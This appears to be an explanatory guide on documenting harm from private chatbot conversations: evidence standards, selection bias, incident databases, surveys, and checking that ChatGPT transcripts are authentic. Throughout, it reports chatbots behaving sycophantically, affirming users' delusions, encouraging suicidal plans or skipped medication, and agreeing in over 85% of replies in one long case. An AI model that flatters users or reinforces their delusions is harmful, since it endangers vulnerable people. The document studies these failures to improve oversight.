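# Documenting harm from private chatbot conversations: standards of evidence and ways to share transcripts without exposing users

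## What a claim of chatbot harm has to show

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in writing or speech. The most widely used, ChatGPT, had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). People use chatbots to write emails and fix code, and also to talk about illness, loneliness, religion and love. Since 2025, a growing number of users and relatives have reported that a chatbot reinforced a delusion (a fixed belief that does not give way to evidence), encouraged a suicide, or led someone to depend on it. The evidence is usually in a private conversation that only the user and the company can read.

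Researchers have a plausible mechanism for some of this harm. Chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text and then adjust towards the replies that human raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so the models learn to agree and flatter, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Echo Chamber of One* that sycophancy combines with human-like design, so that user and chatbot build up an unusual belief together, turn by turn. This mechanism doesn't establish that it happened to a particular person, which is much harder to document.

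### How the reports accumulated

Journalists publicized the first large group of cases. Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (June 2025) described a man who had used ChatGPT for help with a construction and gardening project. His wife said that within about twelve weeks he had come to believe he had created a sentient AI, lost his job, and been involuntarily committed to a hospital. Some users later told their stories under their own names. CBS News's *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opened with a 54-year-old woman who had gone to a beach for a date with someone who never came.

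The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. About half came from users and half from people close to users, and four described a death by suicide. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* reports that researchers there read the conversations of 19 users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

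In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, and other lawsuits followed (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined twelve ChatGPT cases into one proceeding (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be.

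### Four questions

A claim of chatbot harm bundles together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to take them apart:

1. Did the conversation happen as shown?
2. Did the person come to harm?
3. Did the chatbot contribute?
4. How often does this happen?

A claim of chatbot harm has to show that the conversation happened as the *transcript* presents it. A transcript is the text of one or more conversations between a user and a chatbot, in whatever form it reaches the reader. A genuine transcript can still mislead if it leaves out passages that would change its meaning. Information from outside the conversation may also have shaped a reply. For example, ChatGPT's memory feature carries details about a user from one conversation into later ones. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that more than 95% of its entries were created without the user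 explicitly asking it to remember something.

Harm means something that happened to the person, such as a psychotic episode, a lost job or a death. An alarming chatbot reply does not prove harm, because the user may have dismissed it. Harm can also be hard to recognise from a written account. When pairs of raters with clinical experience judged whether each of the 185 Human Line reports described a delusion, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts, written afterwards, often left out how firmly the person had held the belief.

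A chatbot contributed to a harm, even if it was not the only cause, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, or would have come later or been milder. The main rival explanation is that an illness was already developing and the chatbot only supplied its subject matter. Au Yeung and colleagues take the danger seriously but concede that the evidence so far cannot rule this out, so they write of "AI-associated" rather than "AI-induced" psychosis.

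Estimating how often harm happens requires a *denominator*, the total number of users or conversations, and a *base rate*, which is how common a condition is in the whole population before anyone applies a test or a flag. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 people in every 10,000 have a first psychotic episode in any given year. Among 900 million users, that would mean 180,000 episodes a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before they fell ill. A journalist could then collect many true stories of this kind, each with a genuine transcript, even though chatbots had caused none of the episodes.

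The stories that reach journalists are also subject to *selection bias*, meaning that they differ systematically from the cases journalists don't see. Dramatic cases travel further than dull ones, and people who chat for hours every night without trouble have no reason to write to a support group. But harm can also go unreported because the person is still deluded, is ashamed, or has died. Nobody can tell from the reports alone which effect is larger.

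An invented case shows how evidence can settle one of the four questions and leave the others open. A 31-year-old bookkeeper talks to a chatbot most nights for seven weeks. His sister then posts nine screenshots in which the chatbot assures him that he has found a hidden code in the tax tables and should ignore relatives who doubt it. The company checks its records and confirms the whole conversation, including the parts she left out. That establishes what was said but not that he was harmed, since he might have been sketching a novel. The family then produces a hospital letter recording a manic episode in the sixth week, which establishes the harm. But the letter also notes that he had been sleeping three hours a night for two weeks before he opened his account, so the mania may have begun before the late-night chatting. A psychiatrist might read everything and conclude that the chatbot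 made the episode longer and worse. Even then, a health ministry couldn't tell from his case how many other bookkeepers are in the same position, and an accurate count from the company wouldn't help his sister understand what happened to him.

### Who holds which record

The records that would answer these questions lie in different hands.

| Holder | What they have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
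| User | Memories, screenshots, account export | The company's internal records; other users' conversations |
| Company | Company-held logs; the denominator | What happened to the person away from the screen |
| Clinicians | History, examination, diagnosis, course of the illness | The conversation, unless the patient shares it |
| Family and friends | How the person slept, worked and behaved, before and after | Most of what the person and the chatbot wrote |

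An *account export*, the file of past conversations that a user can request from the provider, is far better evidence than a handful of screenshots. The ChatGPT exports that Zaman and Hoque analysed went back to each donor's first use and gave a time for every message. *Company-held logs* are the provider's own records of conversations, with times, model versions and safety flags, which automatic systems place on worrying content. A user's memory is the weakest record, especially for the days that matter most. One man told Futurism that he remembered little of a ten-day descent into paranoid delusion that ended in a psychiatric ward.

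Relatives notice things that the user does not. In the Human Line reports, the share describing loss of insight (the person no longer recognised that something was wrong) was 37.9 percentage points higher among relatives than among users. Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true: people in a delusional state cannot easily report their own loss of insight, and relatives may write in mainly about the worst cases.

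Clinicians can provide evidence that no transcript could show. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks and came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. His doctors established that neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, that he had not used drugs, and that a physical examination showed no disorder. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time. These findings rule out several other explanations, but not all of them, because a first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood in people who have never used a chatbot.

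Au Yeung and colleagues describe the result as fragmented knowledge: clinicians see the patients, developers see the logs but lack the clinical training to interpret them, and regulators can act but have no signal to act on. Only the company can count cases, and it is also the defendant in the lawsuits, so outsiders have reason to want its counts checked.

### Why transcripts are unusually sensitive

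Chatbot records contain sensitive material, which makes it hard to solve the problem by pooling them and letting everyone read them. In the survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered them more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than texts and phone calls.

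Chatbot conversations often contain personal information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found it in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from the same donation project. Both studies used a language model to classify the text, so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, but their order of magnitude is hard to dismiss. A chatbot history holds questions, as a search history does, but it also holds people's explanations of why they were asking, and it may include months of such explanations about work, family, belief and illness.

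Some of what people tell chatbots could get them into serious trouble. Women who took part in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) had asked chatbots about abortion, contraception and sexual health, and six of them pointed out that the government might subpoena such conversations. The Stanford team's paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), describes one user who repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot and another who came to believe in a duty to kill OpenAI employees. A researcher who receives a transcript like that may have evidence of a crime as well as of an illness.

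Transcripts also expose people who never used the chatbot. *Trust No Bot* (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that users gave identifiable details about other people as well as themselves. A user may mention a husband's affair or a colleague's drinking in a conversation about something else, and neither of them has agreed to the disclosure.

The usual safeguard is *de-identification*, removing or altering details in a record that could identify a person. It works best on details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, but a long account of an unusual life can identify its author even without names.

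Consent is weakest in the cases that matter most. Thirteen of the 185 Human Line reports concerned people under 18. An adult in the middle of a delusion may be eager to publish everything and mortified a year later. In four of the seven suits whose plaintiffs first asked the California court to join their cases, relatives are suing on behalf of a user who has died. The relatives may have the legal right to use the conversations, but nobody can now find out whether the user would have wanted strangers to read them.

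### How much proof a decision needs

How much evidence a decision requires depends on what people will do with the finding and how serious a mistake would be. The amount matters because each further piece of evidence reduces someone's privacy.

A warning needs the least evidence. If a clinic tells its staff to ask new patients about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs, and the concern proves false, the clinic loses a few minutes per patient. The 185 unverified reports are enough to justify that kind of warning. Morrin and colleagues present them as a preliminary *signal*, a pattern in reports that suggests a possible new harm and warrants further study, and they explicitly make no claim about how common the harm is or what causes it. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the debate over whether "AI psychosis" deserves to be a diagnosis should not delay action.

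A research finding has to hold up when other people try to disprove it, and the evidence it needs depends on its wording. A few authentic transcripts are enough to show that chatbots sometimes affirm delusions. To show that chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, researchers need to compare users with similar people who used chatbots less or differently, however many distressing transcripts they have.

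A company deciding whether to change its product can often act on less evidence than a scientist would want, because it can test the model directly and reverse the change if it turns out badly. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after finding it excessively sycophantic. To make that decision, it needed evidence about the model's replies but not a diagnosis of any user.

In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the defendant can challenge every piece of evidence. What the plaintiff has to prove depends on the claim. A wrongful-death suit has to connect the product to a particular person's death. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the eight states accuse OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices for marketing ChatGPT as safe. Such a case depends largely on what the company told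 the public and what it knew at the time.

OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court, because it says first filings often leave out much of the story. This is sound advice about who is liable for a death, even though the company has an obvious interest in giving it. But it would be bad advice for a psychiatrist whose sleepless patient has just been told by a chatbot that he is a prophet. She has to decide what to do that afternoon, and the questions she needs to ask take little time or effort.

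## Weighing reports from social media, the press and support groups

Most claims of chatbot harm begin as a post, a news story or an entry on a support group's web form. If true, such a report shows that a harm can happen and helps other people recognize it. A 2025 Futurism article described a woman with bipolar disorder and a man with schizophrenia who had each controlled their illness with medication for years, but stopped taking it after becoming absorbed in a chatbot. In the man's chat logs, Microsoft's Copilot went along with his plan not to sleep. A psychiatrist who reads this can ask new patients about late-night chats and missed pills, which is useful even if such patients are very rare.

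Public reports of harm from chatbot conversations can't show how often such harm happens or whether it is becoming more common. Those are claims about all chatbot users, and the public sees only the cases that make it through several stages of selection.

### How a case becomes public

First, the harm has to occur. Then someone has to notice it, blame the chatbot and post about it. Other people have to share the post widely enough for a journalist to see it, and the journalist has to pick it over other stories. A case can drop out at any of these steps. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar funnel for AI incidents of every kind. The number of cases that come out at the end is a product:

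public reports = users × incidence × P(noticed) × P(blamed on the chatbot) × P(posted) × P(amplified) × P(picked by a journalist)

Incidence is the share of users who come to harm in a given period. Each P is the probability that a case passes that filter, given that it passed the earlier ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that journalists have found 300 cases among 900 million users. If one real case in ten surfaces, there are 3,000 real cases, or one per 300,000 users. If one in a thousand surfaces, there are 300,000, or one per 3,000 users. Plausible assumptions can produce either rate. Five filters that each let through 63% of cases pass about one in ten overall, and five that each let through 25% pass about one in a thousand. Researchers have no good measurements of any of the five.

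Trends in public reports are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the number of users grows by half in a year, and relatives become twice as likely to blame the chatbot because they have read about other cases. The number of reports would triple even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

The formula also assumes that a chatbot contributed to every reported harm. In the earlier illustration, 180,000 ChatGPT users a year would have a first psychotic episode even if chatbots had no effect. If journalists reported one in 600 of those episodes and mentioned a chatbot, they would again have 300 cases. Masley (2025) made this type of argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, comparing the stories with the size of the user base to dispute headlines about tens of thousands of deluded users. It is a good argument against inferring an epidemic from a collection of articles,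 but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because thousands of real cases could produce the same articles.

### Hidden cases and sudden surges

Some of the worst cases are the least likely to surface. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If nobody had looked at her conversations, nothing would have connected her death to a chatbot. Shame and continuing delusion keep other cases hidden. In the 185 Human Line Project accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, all eight descriptions of a recovery came from users themselves. This is consistent with people tending to report their own delusions only after emerging from them.

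Public reports also tend to miss slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues judge that news-based databases are most likely to include acute, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who speak up, and least likely to include harm that is gradual and hard to attribute. For example, someone who sees a little less of his friends each month for two years is unlikely to make the news. Public reports therefore probably understate dependence more than they understate suicide.

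News coverage, by contrast, brings in reports from people who would otherwise have said nothing. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man who read a newspaper article that mentioned the Human Line support group, contacted the group and later became one of its moderators. A man interviewed for the Pulitzer Center had already recovered from a crisis involving the chatbot Grok when, months later, he came across an article about the same group. Futurism's article asked readers for more stories. Reports can therefore surge after a big story even if the harms happened long before, as also happens with reports of drug side effects. Such reports may well be true, but anyone looking for a trend should plot them by the date of the harm instead of the date of the report.

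Only 86 of the 185 Human Line reports include a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update and let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats, but they concede that growing use could explain the cluster. The timing of the survey could also have contributed, since the responses date from 7 August 2025 onwards, when events from that spring and summer were still recent.

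The Human Line Project, a support group that has also passed transcripts to researchers, had gathered 414 cases in 31 countries by early May 2026, according to a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News. In January, Michigan Public reported that the group had around 200 members. One figure counts cases and the other counts members, and the group was becoming better known, so the figures don't show that harm doubled in four months. Checking also reduces the number of raw submissions. Morrin and colleagues started with 237 and discarded 52 that were empty, duplicated or had too little detail to use.

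The design of a form can create a pattern too. In the Human Line data, 54.7% of users reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the people whom relatives and friends wrote about. The relatives' form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the lower figure isn't evidence that relatives mostly describe people who had been well.

### How incident databases turn news into records

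Claims that AI incidents are rising usually draw on two public databases. In the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit links, mostly to news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses language models to sort clusters of related articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. At the time, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

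A record in either database may represent one person, many people or nobody in particular. The AI Incident Database files the Futurism article under a single incident involving "several reported users", though the article describes at least five people in crisis. The OECD monitor can instead split one event into several records, because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window. A report of a death, a report of the family's lawsuit eight months later and a feature on the anniversary could each become a separate incident.

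Some records don't describe a distinct event. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* combines eight articles, all dated 31 October 2025, into one incident. They cover Character.AI's restrictions on users under 18, OpenAI's statistics on users in distress, an update to GPT-5 and a warning not to share personal data with ChatGPT. Two of the eight have the same headline. The monitor's own notes classify three of the articles as background information and one as a hazard.

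These quirks carry over into research that reuses the records. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, each represented by one media article. That is reasonable for cataloguing how organisations respond to incidents, which was their purpose, but the total is not suitable as a count of harms.

### A precise question about self-harm

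Mengesha and colleagues try to get more out of such data by defining the question first. Their monitoring questions specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, they consider conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations per calendar year involve the AI system encouraging such thoughts or behaviour or failing to discourage them. Because this counts conversations, it doesn't directly measure how many people were hurt.

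The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which had two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those records rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two "composite narratives", reports about a general pattern rather than a particular event. One was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot personas that promote harm. Only six of the twelve records concerned individual people. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

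They then estimated the totals from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models gave undesired replies in such conversations. From those figures, the researchers put the undesired share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Combining this with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots gave the following:

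| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the total number of harmful conversations rose while the risk per conversation fell. The framework classifies this trend as "mitigating" with a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

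Separating harm from exposure is better than counting headlines, but the finding that risk fell depends on one company's assessment of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by OpenAI's share of undesired replies. Their risk per conversation is therefore just OpenAI's share, applied to every chatbot in the country. OpenAI also measured that share on deliberately challenging conversations, which probably makes the totals too high. They argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. That helps with ChatGPT, but not with competitors whose models may have improved more slowly or not at all.

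### Reviews of press reports

Reviews collect many public reports, which makes patterns easier to see but doesn't make the reports more reliable. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ramos, was an early example. They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025, covering 30 chatbots and mental health apps. They found reports of suicide, self-harm, psychosis, violence, eating disorders and sexual harassment. They call the result "necessarily anecdotal", and it works well as a list of harms to watch for.

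The weakness of Frances and Ramos's account is that it mixes real incidents with stress tests, in which someone pretends to be a vulnerable user. It presents one real incident as a stress test, saying that someone tested the companion app Replika by expressing an intent to kill the Queen. The BBC article they cite is about a man who really wanted to kill her. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes him as a 21-year-old whose messages became evidence in court. But its table of cases includes him twice, once under psychosis and once under homicide, although he killed nobody.

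In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) screened 214 news articles and kept 71 about 36 separate cases. Two people coded each article for the severity of the outcome, the type of evidence and the wording used about cause. Among the 61 articles with these details, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. Most used cautious words such as "alleged". Five said outright that the chatbot caused the outcome, and only one of them relied on chat logs. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation.

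The review grades how severe the reported outcomes were but deliberately doesn't grade how credible the reports are. Its percentages are easy to misread because they are based on articles, so a heavily covered death counts several times. Of the 61 articles, 35 described a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation, for a total of 47, although the whole review covers only 36 cases. The abstract nevertheless calls the articles cases, as does Stuff (2026), which rightly warned that the numbers reflect what gets reported. In addition, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults, but this may only mean that newspapers seldom write about teenagers who recover.

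A later review can count the same media stories again. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists all 36 of Chung and colleagues' media cases as a single item, "Case 13", in its table of cases. Reports of the same death in a newspaper, a database and two reviews are evidence of only one death.

### Asking people instead of waiting for them

A survey avoids several filters because researchers approach people who would never have contacted a journalist. However, detecting rare events requires very large samples. If one person in 10,000 is affected each year, a survey that asks 5,000 people about themselves will probably find nobody.

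In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about AI psychosis in themselves and people they knew. *Open Thread 395* asked readers to commit to the survey before they learned its topic, so that those with a story to tell would not answer more often than others. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports that, of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said that they or someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and together they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 close contacts (100 friends plus 50 relatives and co-workers). That makes 623,400 people and a rate of about one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year.

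He then read the descriptions. Sixty were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had other major risk factors, such as drug use.
- 16 had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group, he estimated a strict rate of one in 100,000.

As a check, Alexander asked how many of the respondents' contacts had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that his guess of 150 contacts per respondent was sensible. It doesn't show that people can spot psychosis in a co-worker, since psychosis is much easier to hide than either of those traits. Alexander accepts that the survey misses cases that friends didn't notice and that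 his readers are not typical of the public. The strict estimate also rests on just six people, and chance could easily have made it three or ten. It leaves out everyone with a risk factor, though chatbots might harm those people most.

Even so, the survey gives a rough order of magnitude, which public reports can't. If Alexander's rates applied to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, between 9,000 and 90,000 people would be affected each year. The Human Line Project's 414 cases would then be between one in 22 and one in 217 of a single year's total. These figures are guesses based on other guesses, but they show that the real number of cases could be much larger than the number reported publicly.

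Hospital records are another source that doesn't depend on journalists, but they are selective too. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that at one large medical centre, 61% of cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. That figure covers only the cases doctors recognised, and it might partly reflect which patients they ask about chatbots, since a doctor may question a new patient more thoroughly than one she has treated for ten years.

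### When a few cases are enough

One objection to this is that people may die while researchers work out how common the harm is. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* concedes that no reliable estimate of frequency exists, but notes that early warnings in medicine often come from case reports, and gives thalidomide as an example. Doctors recognised that drug's danger around 1961, after seeing severe limb malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it in early pregnancy.

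A few cases were strong evidence there because such malformations were otherwise extremely rare, and several in one practice were unlikely to be a coincidence. Suicide and psychosis are far more common, so a handful of cases can't show that chatbots raise the overall risk.

Some claims don't depend on how common the harm is. If an authentic transcript shows a chatbot explaining a suicide method to a 14-year-old who has said he wants to die, the product has failed, and the company should fix it even if this happened only once. A few well-documented cases justify a response when the conversations themselves show what went wrong and the remedy is easy to try and to undo, as with better crisis messages. A few cases aren't enough to justify a law forbidding chatbots to discuss suicide at all, because it would also cut off people whom the conversations help. Legislators would need to know roughly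 how many people these conversations help and how many they harm.

### A checklist for a public report

The questions below help grade a single report. If most of the answers are weak, the report is a lead to follow up. If the answers about the source, the conversation and the harm are strong, it is a documented case of harm after chatbot use. If the answers about timing and other causes are also strong, it is worth asking a clinician to judge whether the chatbot contributed. Even a high grade doesn't show how common the harm is.

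| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the source? | An anonymous post, or a story copied from another outlet | A witness whom the reporter interviewed, and a second person who confirms the account |
| Who has read the conversation? | Only the person telling the story | A reporter or clinician who read all of it |
| What shows the harm? | The storyteller's description | A medical, police or court record |
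| What happened first? | The report gives no dates | Dates for chatbot use and for the first signs of illness |
| What else could explain it? | The report doesn't consider other causes | It covers earlier illness, drugs, lost sleep and recent stress |
| How did the case surface? | Through an appeal for stories, or a lawyer's press release | Through a clinic or study that looked at every patient |
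| Is it a new case? | Age, place and dates match a case already reported | Someone has checked it against known cases |
| Does the wording fit the evidence? | "Caused", "epidemic" | "Alleged", "may have contributed" |

The sister's post about the bookkeeper, with nine screenshots and no dates, would start as a lead. The hospital letter would raise the post's grade because it adds a medical record and a timeline, even though it weakens her case against the chatbot.

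## Checking that a transcript is authentic and complete

A reader can't tell from the nine screenshots that the bookkeeper's sister posted whether the transcript has been altered or is incomplete. How much a checker can establish depends largely on the form of the transcript they receive.

### Five forms and their gaps

The table starts with the form that is easiest to alter and ends with the one that a user can't alter at all.

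| Form | How someone could alter it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | By typing | Times, model version, settings, anything the person didn't copy |
| Screenshot | By editing the page in a browser before taking the picture | Everything off the screen, usually including the date |
| Account export | By editing a text file, though consistent changes take care | Deleted chats, the company's hidden instructions, possibly stored memories |
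| Shared link | By choosing which version of the chat to show; the user can't rewrite the replies | Later messages, custom instructions, memory, other chats |
| Company-held logs | Only the company could | Whatever the company has deleted or never recorded |

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, warn that people can easily forge screenshots and edit exported text without leaving a trace. A shared link is harder to fake because the reader loads the conversation from the provider's website, but the user still controls what appears there. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the chat as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and it may cover only a single reply. The link stops working if the user deletes the chat, so a checker should save a dated copy immediately.

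People who open a shared link also can't see the user's custom instructions, which are standing directions for all chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. A user could tell ChatGPT to call him a prophet whenever he mentions numbers, then share the resulting conversation, in which every word would be authentic. The account export could reveal this because it includes custom instructions. An export is easier to alter than a link but leaves out much less, so it makes sense to check one against the other.

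Memory is harder to reconstruct. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail can all shape a reply. ChatGPT sometimes lists these sources under a reply, but the list can be incomplete, and shared links omit it. Even when a user has turned memory off, OpenAI may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which are the ones that claims of harm are most likely to involve.

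The provider gives the model system instructions that come before the user's first message. Users normally can't see these instructions, so a checker who needs the exact text has to get it from the provider.

### What a ChatGPT export contains

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains that users with free or paid personal accounts can request an export from their settings. People with Business or Enterprise accounts can't, which is a problem if the harmful conversation was on a work account. The file can take seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours.

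The download is a ZIP archive. difegam's *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation for an independent conversion tool, lists the archive's contents. Conversations are in JSON files, which contain structured text that any text editor can open and change. The archive also includes a version to read in a browser, an account profile, the user's ratings of replies, and a manifest that gives the name and size of every file. The documentation lists no separate file for saved memories or OpenAI's system instructions, so a checker should also record the memory settings screen.

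Saved memories can point to missing chats. OpenAI stores them separately from the chat history, and they can remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from. If a bookkeeper's saved memories mentioned a code in the tax tables but none of his exported chats did, the checker would have reason to ask what he had deleted.

Individual messages can include a time and a model name. One record posted in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, has the time 1725512345.12345 and the model name "gpt-4o". The time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It converts to 04:59 UTC on 5 September 2024, which was 21:59 the evening before in Los Angeles. A reader who took 04:59 as a Los Angeles user's local time could mistake an ordinary evening chat for a sign of sleeplessness.

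The same model name can cover several versions. OpenAI's overly flattering update of April 2025 was a version of GPT-4o, so the name alone wouldn't show whether a user had talked to that version. The date of the message would help, but only the company can confirm which version answered a particular user.

Exports also preserve versions of a conversation that the user doesn't normally see. Editing an earlier message or asking for a new answer to the same question splits the conversation into branches, and the file marks one as current. difegam's converter, like the ChatGPT screen, follows only the current branch. If someone asks whether to stop taking lithium, gets a cautious answer, and edits the question until the chatbot agrees, a readable copy might show only the last attempt. The checker should look for the earlier attempts in the original JSON files.

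Exported custom instructions may also differ from those in effect during the conversation, because the user may have changed them since. OpenAI's help page states in one place that changes apply immediately to existing conversations and in another that they affect only future ones. The checker should therefore ask the user when the instructions last changed and treat the exported instructions as uncertain evidence of what the model received.

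### The checking procedure

A careful check takes six steps.

1. **Obtain the whole export.** Ask the user to stop writing in the conversation and to delete nothing. If possible, watch the user request and download the file, and keep the message announcing that it is ready.
2. **Preserve the original.** Calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from its contents. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different result. Send the hash to a second person and work only on a copy. The hash can later show that nobody has changed the file since that day, but not that the user left it alone before then.
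3. **Compare it with the live account.** Ask the user to sign in on the checker's computer and open the conversation there. This does much the same job as a shared link without creating a page that anyone with the address can read. The checker's own computer is safer because people can alter how a page looks in their own browser.
4. **Test the times and order.** Each reply should come after the message it answers, and each model name should belong to a model that was available on that date. File sizes should match the manifest. A mismatch calls for an explanation, but a match proves little, because a careful forger could change the manifest too.
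5. **Match events to outside evidence.** Compare the conversation with emails, purchases, medical appointments and messages to friends. If the bookkeeper told the chatbot on a Tuesday that he had just walked out of work, his employer should have a record of it.
6. **Read what surrounds the quoted lines.** Look for fiction, role-play, jokes, earlier warnings and later corrections, as well as for further harm.

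Quoting only part of a transcript can favor either side of a dispute about harm. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke police into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger and delusions, but later ones urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day. An excerpt with only the early replies or only the later ones would misrepresent how ChatGPT responded to him.

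*Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) reports that investigators can recover chat history and other traces from a computer even after deletion. Searching a computer this way exposes far more than one conversation, so it suits a lawsuit or a criminal inquiry better than a news story. The method matters more when a chatbot runs entirely on the user's own computer, because no company holds a second copy.

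### Allan Brooks: a full transcript

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. The *New York Times* and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, each analysed it in full.

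Because Adler had the whole conversation, he could measure how often ChatGPT agreed with Brooks. Selected screenshots could all show agreement even if the chatbot had usually disagreed. Adler ran the conversation through classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which OpenAI had developed as part of research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. To judge how unusual these percentages are, a researcher would also need the results for ordinary long conversations.

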